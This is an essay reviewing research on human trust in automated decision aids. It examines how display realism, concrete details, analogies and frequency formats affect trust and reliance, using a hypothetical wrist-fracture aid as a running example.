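A simpler formula makes the inertia easier to see. It is a simplification for illustration, with trust and capability both on a scale from 0 to 1:

new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (capability − old trust)

Trust changes more slowly than capability, which produces overtrust after a breakdown and distrust after a repair. When capability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, trust falls from 0.90 to 0.78, 0.70 and then 0.64 over three observations, which is still 0.14 too high. If technicians then restore the capability to 0.9, trust is 0.26 too low, and two more observations raise it only to 0.72 and then 0.77.

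Ji Gao and John Lee used an equation of this form in 2006, with random variation added. In their version, trust moves toward what the operator believes the automation can do rather than what it can actually do. The display can therefore affect trust by changing that belief.

The formula also shows how the feedback loop can magnify small differences. Suppose two operators switch to manual control when their trust falls below their self-confidence, which is 0.65 for one and 0.60 for the other. When both operators' trust falls to 0.64, the first turns the controller off, never sees that the technicians have repaired it, and stays at 0.64. The second keeps it on, and their trust recovers. *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (Renata and Lee) uses a dynamic model to study a similar question in teams, whether members' trust converges or drifts apart. Earlier studies assumed that it converges,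 but they typically lasted only hours or days, which may be too short to show what happens on a long space mission.

Trust changes less regularly than the formula predicts. Lee and See report that it depends heavily on the automation's worst behavior, and that people continue to trust a system less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improves. A small fault with unpredictable results can also reduce trust more than a large but constant error, which operators can learn to correct for.

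Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang built some of this into a model in 2021. Each success adds to one tally and each failure to another, and predicted trust is the first tally's share of the total. For example, if the tallies are 8 and 2, predicted trust is 0.80. If a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, the next success would raise trust to 0.82, while a failure would lower it to 0.67. As the tallies grow, each new event changes predicted trust less, so it stabilizes. Their model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's equation on data from a later experiment.

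In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether observed mistakes reduce trust by violating expectations. They had 218 people evaluate six job applicants with the help of an AI system. Three of the system's scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 percent too low. Participants also had the applicants' CVs, so they could notice the errors. The inaccurate scores lowered trust, and violated expectations statistically accounted for all of this effect. Violated expectations accounted for only part of the effect on how closely participants followed the scores.

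The result fits Lee and See's view that trust changes when experience departs from what people expect. But Hunsicker and colleagues measured the violation of expectations, not emotion. They also gave it this central role only while writing the paper, after registering a different analysis. The experiment therefore does not settle whether feeling or reasoning changes trust.

### Later models of trust

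Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the research that followed Lee and See and published a revised model in 2015. They divide trust into three parts according to what makes it vary, and McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) summarize these parts in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, risk and mood, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. So two doctors can trust the same aid differently, and one doctor's trust can change between a quiet morning and a hectic night. Hoff and Bashir also propose that a system's appearance and style of communication matter only to the extent that people think they affect its performance. Appearance therefore has less independent influence in their model than in an account where feeling dominates.

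In 2021, John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review, and Erin Chiou proposed a larger change. The earlier model describes a person who takes in information about a machine and decides whether to use it. Chiou and John Lee describe a relationship in which both sides adjust. They argue that designers should aim for responsivity, meaning automation that adapts to the person and the situation, more than for calibrated trust. For example, if a doctor keeps overruling the wrist aid on blurred images, a responsive aid might ask for a clearer image. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee say trust needs rethinking because capable, interactive AI fits poorly with the older picture of a machine that does a well-defined task while a human supervises. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the 2021 theory is still conceptual, and that few empirical studies have tried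 to build models on it.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, look more closely at the first steps of the loop, where people take in information. They start from the premise that users cannot observe trustworthiness directly and see only cues to it in the AI's output, in information about how the system works, or in the way it interacts with them. Users may examine these cues carefully, but they often use mental shortcuts. In earlier focus groups with 109 people, for instance, participants routinely judged websites by reputation and other people's recommendations.

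These shortcuts resemble Lee and See's analogical process. Liao and Sundar predict that people who lack the motivation or ability to examine a system closely will use them. They also warn that a dishonest company can manipulate cues to win trust that its product does not deserve. They therefore recommend "expensive" cues, which take the maker money or effort to provide and so are harder to fake. An independent audit would be a more expensive cue than a reassuring sentence on the screen.

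Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, analyze where judgments of trustworthiness go wrong. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives, and adapt psychological models of how people judge each other's personalities. In their model, an accurate judgment requires that a relevant cue is available to the user, and that the user detects it and interprets it properly. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, failed to detect the two abbreviations that indicated dead reckoning, and gave the map too much weight.

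People also apply different standards to the same cues. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues asked people about virtual doctors and found levels of trust ranging from none to complete. The participants differed in what they compared the virtual doctor with, how they thought it worked, and which cues they looked for. Whether third parties were involved in developing and testing the system also strongly influenced their judgments.

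Schlicker and colleagues propose that one person's assessment of a system becomes a cue for the next person. A hospital that approves the wrist aid gives its doctors a reason to trust it, and a senior doctor who praises the aid gives junior doctors another. If the hospital was wrong, people who have never checked any of the aid's results may trust it by mistake.

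## The claim about concrete details and the studies behind it

Nobody can watch an algorithm at work, so much of what a doctor knows about the wrist aid comes from its screen. Lee and See therefore devote a section of their review to the content and format of displays, where they make the claim about concrete details. They write that trust tends to increase when a display "provides concrete details that are consistent and clearly organized," and base this on a handful of studies of websites. They then discuss automation that helps people find targets or inspect aircraft, and conclude that an "emphasis on concrete realistic representations" can raise trust, which is a second version of the claim.

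### What the claim is about

Both versions concern how a display presents information, not how much it discloses about the system's workings. Suppose the wrist aid's screen shows a photograph of the company that built it and the company's street address. These details are concrete, but the doctor can't learn from them how the aid finds fractures. The doctor could learn that from a line of plain text, with no photograph, explaining that the aid looks for breaks in the outline of the bone. The claim implies that the photograph and address will raise trust, but it doesn't cover the plain-text explanation. Lee and See separately advise designers to reveal a system's algorithms.

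Two paragraphs earlier, Lee and See use "detail" in another sense, where the level of detail is the part of a system that a piece of information concerns. A reader who confuses the two senses could take the claim as evidence that information about each function raises trust, which the studies behind it did not test.

The two versions of the claim also differ. The first requires consistency and order, so a tidy page of text with names, dates and an address satisfies it. The second requires realism instead. Lee and See find a similar pattern in the evidence for each, but a study can support one version without supporting the other.

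Neither version of the claim is a recommendation, and none of Lee and See's design recommendations is to add concrete details. They introduce the website studies by remarking that trust often depends on surface features with "no obvious link to the true capabilities of the system." They also concede that little research has examined how interface features affect feelings, although they expect vivid details to affect trust mainly through feelings.

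### Websites that people find credible

The largest study in the passage, published by B. J. Fogg and colleagues in 2001, is an online survey of more than 1,400 people. They found that a website's credibility depends heavily on its "real-world feel." According to Lee and See, this includes how fast the site responds, whether it lists a physical address and whether it has photographs of the organization. The address and photographs are concrete details, but response speed is not, so "real-world feel" covers more than concrete details.

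A survey can show what people associate with credible websites, but to learn whether a physical address raises trust, researchers would have to add one to some copies of a site and leave it off others. An address is also useful evidence, because customers can check it and use it to find the company if something goes wrong. People who look for one may be reasoning sensibly about fraud. If so, any increase in trust depends on what they learn from the address, and uninformative details would not have the same effect.

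In an experiment the same year, Fogg and a partly different team found that a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. This result fits the claim poorly, since an informal photograph is just as concrete as a formal one but lowered trust. Readers were presumably responding to what each picture suggested about the author. A formal portrait fits the common idea of an expert, which would make this a case of Lee and See's analogical process, where people trust by category. The paper's title describes the findings as "early study results", and Lee and See do not give the number of participants.

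Kim and Moon studied the interfaces of online banks in 1998, and Lee and See cite them for the finding that cool colors and a balanced layout can induce trust. Colors and layout are visual features, not details about a system, so the study offers some support for the words "clearly organized" but none for "concrete details."

Karvonen and Parkkinen's 2001 study of the signs people use to judge websites is closer to the wording of the claim. The sites people trusted tended to be mostly text, use empty space as part of their structure, group their contents strictly and show real photographs. These sites did combine concrete pictures with clear order, but we cannot tell from a list of shared features which of them earned the trust. People may trust an established company's site because of its reputation, and the company may also hire good designers. The preference for text also fits poorly with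 the second version of the claim, because text is far from a realistic representation.

Immediately after making the claim, Lee and See warn against adding photographs to win trust, citing a two-page 2002 paper by Riegelsberger and Sasse, *Face it – Photos don't make a Web site trustworthy*. Photographs can make a site harder to use, and some visitors see them as manipulative. The second problem is more serious for a decision aid, because a doctor who suspects that a photograph of a smiling radiologist is there only to make the aid look reliable has a reason to trust the company less.

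As Lee and See summarize them, none of these studies compared consistent details with inconsistent ones. The nearest evidence is a 2001 speech experiment by Gong and colleagues, described later in the review. People trusted a system more when it used only synthetic speech than when it mixed synthetic and human speech. Human speech is more realistic, so people trusted the more realistic version less. This supports the word "consistent" in the first version of the claim and counts against the idea in the second that realism alone raises trust.

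Lee and See also draw on research about trust between people. Zheng and colleagues found in 2001 that trust grows quickly when people talk face to face but not when they only exchange text. They also found that trust formed face to face carries over to later text messages. Cassell and Bickmore suggested giving computers the social cues of face-to-face conversation so that people would trust them. Lee and See are wary of this because a machine that converses like a person may lead users to expect human abilities that it lacks.

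The website studies are also limited because they measured whether a site, an article or an organization seemed trustworthy. Participants did not have to decide repeatedly whether to follow a recommendation that might be wrong. Lee and See rely on three studies of automation for evidence about such decisions.

### Target cues in realistic terrain

The most important of the three is an experiment by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens. Lee and See cite it for the finding that more realistic images "increased trust" and led people to rely more on the automation. It was published as *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of a scene. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in the terrain below, which was shown at two levels of realism. The display gave cues for some of the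 targets, and the cues were either 100 or 75 percent reliable.

The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. Realism "increased reliance on the cuing information when those data were reliable."

Lee and See's summary is stronger than this finding in two respects. They report an increase in trust, whereas the finding concerns reliance, and they themselves insist on the difference. They also leave out the condition that the cues were reliable. This matters because people who rely more on cues that are always right are relying on them appropriately, at least for the targets that the cues mark.

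A year earlier, Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the review outright. They reported that the realism of the images did not directly influence trust in the display. The two abstracts describe very similar experiments:

| | Yeh and Wickens | *Display signaling in augmented reality* |
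|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 military personnel | 16 military personnel |
| Task | Find targets camouflaged in terrain | Find targets camouflaged in terrain |
| Realism of the terrain | Two levels | Two levels |
| Reliability of the cues | 100% or 75% | 100% or 75% |
| Navigation | Half steered, half watched the route of someone who steered | Participants piloted an unmanned aircraft |
| Effect of the cues on attention | Fewer unexpected targets noticed, less so with unreliable cues | Fewer unexpected targets noticed, less so with unreliable cues |
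| Effect of realism | No direct influence on trust | More reliance on reliable cues |

Yeh (2000) gives a third account in a dissertation supervised by Wickens, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*. Its summary of the results uses almost the same words as the conference paper, including the sentence that realism did not directly influence trust. The three accounts very probably describe the same sixteen people. This is an inference, because Yeh and Wickens do not say so in the abstracts, but the only visible mismatch is that the 2001 abstract leaves out the comparison between steering and watching.

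If the 2000 and 2001 conclusions come from one experiment, they are compatible, because people can rely on a cue more without trusting it more. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to the lower visibility of the targets. A camouflaged target is harder to pick out in lifelike terrain than in a simplified scene, and people who cannot find it on their own have good reason to look where the cue points.

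Suppose a searcher expects the cue to be right 75 percent of the time, and can find 90 percent of the targets alone in simple terrain but only 60 percent in realistic terrain. When the cue and the searcher's eye disagree, it makes sense to go by eye in simple terrain and follow the cue in realistic terrain. The searcher relies on the cue more in realistic terrain, even though their opinion of it hasn't changed. In Lee and Moray's equation, where reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, only self-confidence has changed.

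Another limitation is that the experiment's realism was in the terrain that people searched, not in the cue, and gave them no additional information about the automation. Adding a photograph or an actual case to the wrist aid's advice is a different kind of change, and might well make the doctor's own task easier. So the experiment that Lee and See rely on most does not test whether concrete details in an aid's advice raise trust in the aid, and Yeh reports that realism had no direct effect on trust.

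### Pilots with a wearable checklist

The second study is a 1999 conference paper by Jennifer Ockerman on overreliance. According to Lee and See, it found that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. Ockerman was working on wearable computers that lead a person through a procedure step by step. An earlier paper, *Preliminary investigation of wearable computers for task guidance in aircraft inspection* (Ockerman and Pritchett, 1998), compared two versions of a voice-activated computer with the usual way of inspecting a small aircraft before takeoff. In the initial results, pilots relied on the computer too much. Ockerman and Pritchett's summary attributes this to the computer in general, without singling out pictures. It also stresses that the design of the interface affected how well the pilots did.

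These computers differ from ordinary decision aids. Ockerman and Pritchett (2000), in *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance*, explain that such a system presents a fixed procedure and has no sensors, so it has no information about the aircraft in front of the pilot. Inspection procedures can't list every possible fault, so they list the most important things to check, and the pilot is supposed to watch for anything else that looks wrong. A pilot who relies too much on the computer may therefore check every item correctly and still miss a fault that isn't listed.

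Detailed pictures could make this more likely without making anyone trust the computer more. A picture of a hinge with the critical bolt in the center shows the pilot exactly where to look, which implies that the pilot need not look elsewhere. People may also follow specific instructions closely because such instructions are meant to be followed that way. Ockerman and Pritchett use "detail" in another sense, to mean how exactly each step of a procedure specifies what to do. "Inspect the aircraft" is accurate and complete, but it has no detail. They recommend detailed procedures for workers who do not know a task well and should follow each step exactly, and looser ones for experienced workers who use the procedure as a guide.

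Screen size is another possible cause. *Improving performance on procedural tasks through presentation of locational procedure context*, a later study of the same inspection task, attributes the blind adherence in the preliminary studies to the devices' small displays. A pilot who sees only a step or two at a time can lose sight of the procedure as a whole. The study's remedy was to show where each step belonged in the procedure. If this explanation is right, the pilots' problem was too little context, and the pictures may have had little to do with it.

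### Degraded images, brightness and urgency

In the third study, presented in 1994, MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty looked at the opposite change. Lee and See cite it as evidence that degraded images can decrease trust in automation that points out targets, but they give no sample size or measure of the effect. They present the result as the reverse of Yeh and Wickens's. However, people may have had a good reason to trust the automation less, because it was likely to make more mistakes if it had to work from the same poor images. A doctor who trusts the wrist aid less on blurred X-rays is showing good resolution, and the drop in trust need not come from the picture being less vivid.

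Lee and See suggest that designers could deliberately adjust image quality to promote appropriate trust. They also suggest that a more or less synthetic voice might help calibrate trust, as a degraded image can. Degrading the image has a drawback when people use it to check the advice. If the wrist aid blurred the X-ray whenever its confidence was low, the doctor would trust it less at the right moments, but would also lose the clear picture needed to find the fracture without the aid's help.

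An abstract signal avoids this problem. In a 1996 experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, participants combined information from several sources, and the brightness of each source on the display indicated its reliability. Participants gave more weight to the reliable sources than to the unreliable ones. Brightness worked, though it is neither concrete nor realistic, because it corresponded to the sources' actual reliability. This is the clearest case in the passage of a display that improved the match between reliance and reliability.

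Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that people complied more with warnings that sounded more urgent, even when many of the warnings were false alarms. Urgency is another surface feature that can change behavior without giving people any information about the system. Lee and See also cite a 1996 study by Entin, Entin and Serfaty to support the point that designers must fit the amount of information to the time available for the decision. This limits any advice to add details, because an emergency doctor with 30 seconds for each X-ray, for example, may not read the details.

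### How far the sources support the claim

The passage makes a good case for the modest conclusion that changing how a system looks or sounds can affect how much people trust it or comply with it, even if the change has nothing to do with how well the system works. The findings on author photographs, bank interfaces and urgent warnings all support this, and they come from quite different settings.

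There is much less evidence that concrete details in particular raise trust. Only the photograph experiment clearly tests adding a concrete detail, and its effect depended on the photograph. The survey and the study of trusted websites describe associations. The automation studies mostly report effects on reliance, which harder searching, narrower attention or poorer input could explain at least as well as concreteness. The passage lacks an experiment in which people get the same information about a decision aid in a concrete and an abstract form, and then rate their trust in it.

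Lee and See argue more broadly that specific instances and striking images arouse stronger feelings than abstract data do, as Finucane, Slovic and colleagues had found in research on risk. Lee and See say only that such features "may have a similar power to influence trust," which was a fair summary of the evidence in 2004. Later authors who cite the sentence about concrete details as an established finding claim more than Lee and See did.

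The phrase "concrete details" also covers too many kinds of information for one experiment to test, so each kind needs its own test. It can mean a realistic picture, the story of one patient, an exact error rate, the name of the company that built the aid, or the reason for a particular recommendation. Only some of these are evidence about the aid. An error rate of 40 percent should lower trust however concretely the screen presents it, while a photograph of the company's offices should not change it.

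### Misplaced faith in realistic displays

In *Naive Realism*, published after the review, Smallman and St. John (2005) summarize a series of studies for the US Navy in which people repeatedly preferred realistic displays, expected to do better with them and then did worse. They attribute this to what they call naive realism, a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from a lifelike picture. Seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so users and designers assume that a display resembling the world will also be easy to read.

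One set of studies compared miniature three-dimensional models of ships and aircraft with conventional flat military symbols on a tactical map. Users liked the models and thought these would help them, but they identified the objects better with the symbols. Many aircraft look alike, so realistic models of them do too, whereas designers had made the symbols easy to tell apart. Perspective can also make it hard to see which way a model is flying. In one of Smallman and St. John's illustrations, two model aircraft appear to be flying in the same direction, although one is flying level toward the southeast and the other is descending toward the east.

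People also misjudge distances in realistic three-dimensional views. Depth shrinks faster with distance than width does in these views, but people tend to assume both shrink at the same rate. So they underestimate how far away things are, and the error grows toward the back of the scene. Smallman and St. John found the same mistake in 71 percent of drawings by a large group of psychology students. The students had no reason to notice it, because the error is too small to matter within arm's reach.

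In the study closest to trust in automation, people monitored a busy display and had to notice changes. One tool automatically detected important changes and listed them in a table. It cut response times by as much as 80 percent and reduced missed changes to zero, but users had underestimated how much it would help. Another tool replayed recent events at high speed, much as they had first looked. Many participants, and many of the researchers' colleagues, expected the replay to be useful, but people did worse with it than with no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones. Users' expectations were therefore poorly calibrated, too high for the realistic replay and too low for the abstract table.

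Smallman and St. John measured preferences, predictions and performance, but not how far people trusted an automated recommendation. Their article is also a short summary of their own work that gives little information about the size of each study. For both reasons, it is weak evidence that realism raises trust in decision aids. It does show that people's confidence in a display can rise with its realism while the display becomes less useful to them. The officers of the Royal Majesty may have had similar confidence in their detailed and convincing map.

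Smallman and St. John had good results with simplified icons that kept the recognizable shape of each object and removed everything that made it hard to identify. Users liked these icons and performed well with them. A designer can apparently keep some of the appeal of a concrete picture by choosing the details that matter for the task.

### Compelling cues that are sometimes wrong

Wickens returned to target cues two decades after the experiment with Yeh. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 psychology students wear an augmented-reality headset and search a room containing 48 similar objects made of colored toy blocks. On each trial, they studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then looked for it, either unaided or with one of three cues. The cue was an arrow pointing to the object's position, a small map with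 the position marked, or an icon, which was a picture of the object that stayed in view during the search.

For half of the students, the cues were always right. The researchers warned the other half that the cues might be wrong, as they were in 17 percent of trials. On those trials, a similar object replaced the target, and the correct response was to select a plain blue block that stood for "not present."

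The students found the right object about 65 percent of the time without a cue. When the cue was right, they were correct 89 percent of the time with the arrow and 80 percent with the icon. When the cue was wrong, accuracy fell to 13 percent with the arrow but only to 43 percent with the icon. The map produced nearly the same pattern as the arrow. The arrow saved about 10 seconds per search, while the icon made people slower than they were with no cue.

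Warden and colleagues conclude that a more realistic and compelling cue is more likely to mislead people when it is wrong. By "realistic" they mean that the arrow is tied to positions in the actual room. They link this conclusion to earlier work on head-up displays, which project information onto a pilot's view of the outside world. Graphics that lined up with real objects helped pilots, but also made them worse at detecting events the display did not show.

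The comparison counts against the claim about concrete details, though. People followed the arrow, an abstract sign, into error far more often than the icon, a realistic picture of a particular object. Warden and colleagues attribute this to checking. Students who had the icon in view could compare it feature by feature with the object in the room, while students with the arrow had to rely on a fading memory of the target. A concrete detail can thus make people less likely to follow an aid blindly, if it gives them something to check the advice against. For example, if an aid marks a crack on an X-ray with an arrow, a picture of a typical hairline crack next to it would help the doctor judge whether the aid is right.

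The gap between 13 and 43 percent probably exaggerates this advantage, because the two cues' errors were not equally misleading. A wrong arrow pointed at the wrong object, while a "wrong" icon still showed the true target, which was not in the room. Each student also saw only two wrong trials with each cue. Warden and colleagues did not measure how accurate the students thought the cues were, so the experiment tested whether students relied on the arrow more, not whether they trusted it more.

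Which cue is better depends on how often the cues are right. Each student in the second group completed 12 trials with each cue, which was right in ten and wrong in two. Across all 12, the percentages work out to about 76 percent correct with the arrow and 74 percent with the icon. The arrow does slightly better because wrong cues are rare. If people kept responding to right and wrong cues in the same way, the icon would do better once the cues were right less than about 77 percent of the time. But people would probably grow more careful with an arrow that was wrong that often, so the cues would have to be even less reliable for the icon to do better.

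Warden and colleagues say their result is consistent with *Display signaling in augmented reality*, but their description of that experiment does not match its abstract. They describe cues that were 85 percent reliable and a comparison between a hand-held display and a headset, and they don't mention realistic terrain. Their description would better fit a 2003 study by Yeh, Wickens and two colleagues, which compared "head up" with "head down" displays. The experiment with sixteen people has thus been cited for two different findings, that realistic images increase trust and that headset cues mislead, but its abstracts don't clearly support either.

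## Specific cases and frequencies compared with percentages

If the wrist aid misses 8 percent of fractures, the screen can show the doctor that percentage, a count (the aid misses the fracture in 8 of every 100 patients with a broken wrist), or the X-ray of one patient whose fracture was missed. Lee and See suggest that concrete details affect trust through feeling. They base this on research in which people judged a risk differently when it was presented through counts, images or single cases than through bare percentages.

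Lee and See argue that concrete information arouses feeling, that feeling changes how people judge a risk, and that whatever changes judged risk may also change trust. They cite research on risk for the first two steps but offer the third only as a possibility. They also do not say whether people judge the risk to be higher or lower, so the argument does not predict that concrete details will increase trust.

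### Feeling and the judgment of risk

Finucane, Slovic and colleagues studied the link between feeling and judged risk in 2000. Many risky technologies bring large benefits, yet people who consider a technology beneficial tend to think its risks are small. The researchers proposed that people base both judgments on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. In one experiment, this tendency was stronger when people had to answer quickly, which left less time to reason. In another, people read about only the benefits or only the risks of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, which the text had not mentioned. These experiments support the idea that feeling shapes judgments of risk, but the researchers did not compare concrete information with abstract information.

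Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, compared frequencies with probabilities. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of patients in hospital with mental disorders, estimated how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated the patient as a high, medium or low risk. Some gave their estimates as probabilities and others as frequencies, such as 20 out of 100 similar patients. At any given likelihood, clinicians who used frequencies rated the patient as a higher risk.

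Frequencies had a similar effect when clinicians received an estimate from someone else. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, a 2004 article by Slovic and three colleagues, reports that 41 percent of clinicians refused to discharge a patient when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence. When they read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so, only 21 percent refused. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind. Twenty out of 100 suggests twenty violent people, while a 20 percent chance suggests one person who will probably harm nobody.

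Frequencies made a given number seem more alarming, but clinicians who answered in frequencies also gave lower estimates on average.

If frequencies work by creating images, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. *Communicating Violence Risk* tested this in a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made decisions more cautious, which supports the explanation, but the effect appeared only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Perhaps they could picture the harm more easily because they had seen more of it. If so, a count of missed fractures may have more effect on an emergency doctor who has treated the consequences than on a student who has not.

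### Vivid failures

In both surveys, the concrete form made clinicians more worried. The surveys concerned patients rather than decision aids, but if trust falls as judged risk rises, a concrete account of an aid's mistakes should lower trust. An X-ray of a child's fracture that the wrist aid missed is as concrete as an X-ray of a fracture that only the aid noticed. The missed fracture may even affect trust more, because trust depends heavily on a system's worst behavior. Lee and See note that bad experiences with other people also outweigh good ones.

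Research on advertising supports the view that vividness can either improve or worsen attitudes. The experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* indicate that its effect depends on how favorable the information available to a person is. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) developed this into the availability-valence hypothesis, which holds that a vivid message brings more related information to mind, and the person's attitude improves or worsens depending on whether that information is good or bad. If the information is mixed, the effects can cancel out, which would explain why many experiments find no effect. If the hypothesis is right, a vivid case on the wrist aid's screen could raise the trust of a doctor who already thinks well of the aid and lower the trust of one who remembers its mistakes.

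### How much vividness persuades

Psychologists also dispute whether vivid information generally influences people more than plain information does. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) recounts that Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all." Taylor and Thompson partly blamed the many ways researchers had made messages vivid. In 1988, they and two colleagues called the effect illusory. In their experiments, people thought a vivid message was more persuasive, but it did not change their attitudes more. A designer who finds a vivid screen convincing therefore cannot assume that it will persuade users, just as the users in Smallman and St. John's studies could not tell which displays would help them.

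Blondé and Girandola reached a more positive conclusion by combining 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages improved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and strengthened intentions to act by 0.39. If a person who saw a vivid message were paired at random with one who saw a plain message, the first would have the more favorable attitude about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect. Without the most extreme results, the effect on attitudes falls to 0.17, or about 55 percent of pairings.

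Even these averages may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures. The spread of results was also weak evidence that small studies with weak effects had gone unpublished, although a formal test for this narrowly missed statistical significance.

Vividness improved attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product, than when it was negative, such as a disease. This fits Kisielius and Sternthal's hypothesis and is another reason to expect vivid successes and vivid failures to have different effects. Personal testimony was associated with larger effects on people's intentions, while experiments comparing concrete with abstract material tended to find smaller effects. One patient's story might therefore influence a doctor more than a concrete description of the aid.

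Experiments on concrete wording have had mixed results. In the three largest, with 288 to 445 participants each, concrete language improved attitudes by 0.26 to 0.33 standard deviations. But in a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly with 171 participants, people agreed less with a concrete editorial than with an abstract one, by 0.46 standard deviations. Frey and Eagly argued that vivid material can distract people from the point of a message.

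In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke (2010) tested whether people believe a statement, which is closer to trust. They wrote statements with the same content in concrete and abstract language. For example, a concrete statement is that visitors to Hamburg can count more bridges than in any other European city, and the abstract version is that Hamburg holds the European record for bridges. People judged the concrete statements more likely to be true, and their greater vividness helped explain the difference.

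This result suggests that concrete details could increase trust without arousing strong feelings, because a doctor may be more likely to believe a concrete statement about the wrist aid. But if the statement is that the aid misses hairline cracks in children, believing it should lower the doctor's trust in the aid.

### Explaining accuracy by analogy

An analogy makes a percentage more concrete by comparing it with something familiar. Research on medical risk shows that this can change people's judgments without making them more accurate. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Barilli and colleagues in which people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. Adding an analogy about drawing a red ball from a jar lowered the ratings to 2.5 and 2.1. The gap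 between them remained 0.4 points, although one risk was nine times the other. In Lee and See's terms, the analogy shifted the level of the judgments without improving their resolution.

More familiar comparisons have worked better. Keller and colleagues found that people who were poor with numbers could tell different levels of risk apart when the risks were compared with smoking a number of cigarettes per day, but not when they saw only a diagram.

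A study by He and colleagues tested whether analogies help people rely appropriately on an AI system. In the study, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. They made a first decision, saw the system's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also read that the system was 75 percent accurate, and a third read the same percentage with an analogy. The analogy compared the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains.

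The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the system or how much they trusted it. The group that saw analogies made fewer correct decisions (48 percent) than the group that saw only the percentage (55 percent) and the group that saw neither (54 percent). The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so all three groups would have done better by always following it. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw analogies from all three domains, and again the analogies did not lead to more appropriate reliance.

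He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, which made relying on it feel riskier. If so, concrete information raised judged risk, as in the surveys of clinicians. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and participants' ratings of trust did not fall. The experiment measured trust and reliance, the last steps in Lee and See's argument, but not whether the analogies aroused any feeling or changed the judged risk, so it cannot show which step failed.

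The participants' comments suggest one reason. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 57 commented on it negatively and 32 positively. Some already understood the percentage, and others knew nothing about French trains. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and so thought the system was too, while another believed French trains ran very efficiently. The effect of an analogy thus depends on what people already think of the thing it mentions, and two people who read the same sentence may adjust their trust in opposite directions.

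Participants who were familiar with the subject of their analogy found it more useful and rated the system as more understandable and predictable, but they did not rely on the system differently. He et al. suspect that people underused the system because they overestimated their own ability, which explaining the system's accuracy would not necessarily correct.

### Showing an aid's confidence as a count

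Many AI systems can estimate how likely each of their recommendations is to be right. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared showing this estimate as a percentage with showing it as a count. They asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge whether the spots in 15 photographs were benign or cancerous. Participants gave a first answer, saw the recommendation of an AI aid that was right in 12 of the 15 cases, and then gave a final answer.

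One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the aid's own confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a percentage that the researchers had corrected to better match how often the aid was right. The fourth group saw the corrected confidence as counts. For example, they read that out of 100 similar samples, the aid would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would actually be benign.

Only the group that saw counts became more likely to switch to the aid's answer as the aid's confidence rose. When participants had made the same mistake as the aid, those who saw only its recommendation became 13 points more confident in their final answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw counts became 2.5 points less confident.

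In the surveys of clinicians, frequencies made patients seem more dangerous at every level of likelihood. With the skin cancer aid, counts instead helped people distinguish its more confident recommendations from its less confident ones. This looks more like better understanding than stronger feeling, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned better with frequencies than with probabilities. But participants who saw counts did not say they understood the aid's confidence any better. Cao and colleagues also did not measure feelings about the aid or trust in it, so their experiment tests whether the format changes reliance but cannot show whether it does so through feeling.

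Counts did not make people rely on the aid more than percentages did. If anything, the corrected percentage had the larger effect on how often people switched to the aid's answer. Counts also did not stop people from following bad advice. When the aid was wrong and contradicted a participant's first answer, people switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases with counts, 14 of 23 with the corrected percentage, 12 of 24 with the uncorrected percentage and 8 of 18 with no confidence information. These differences were not statistically significant.

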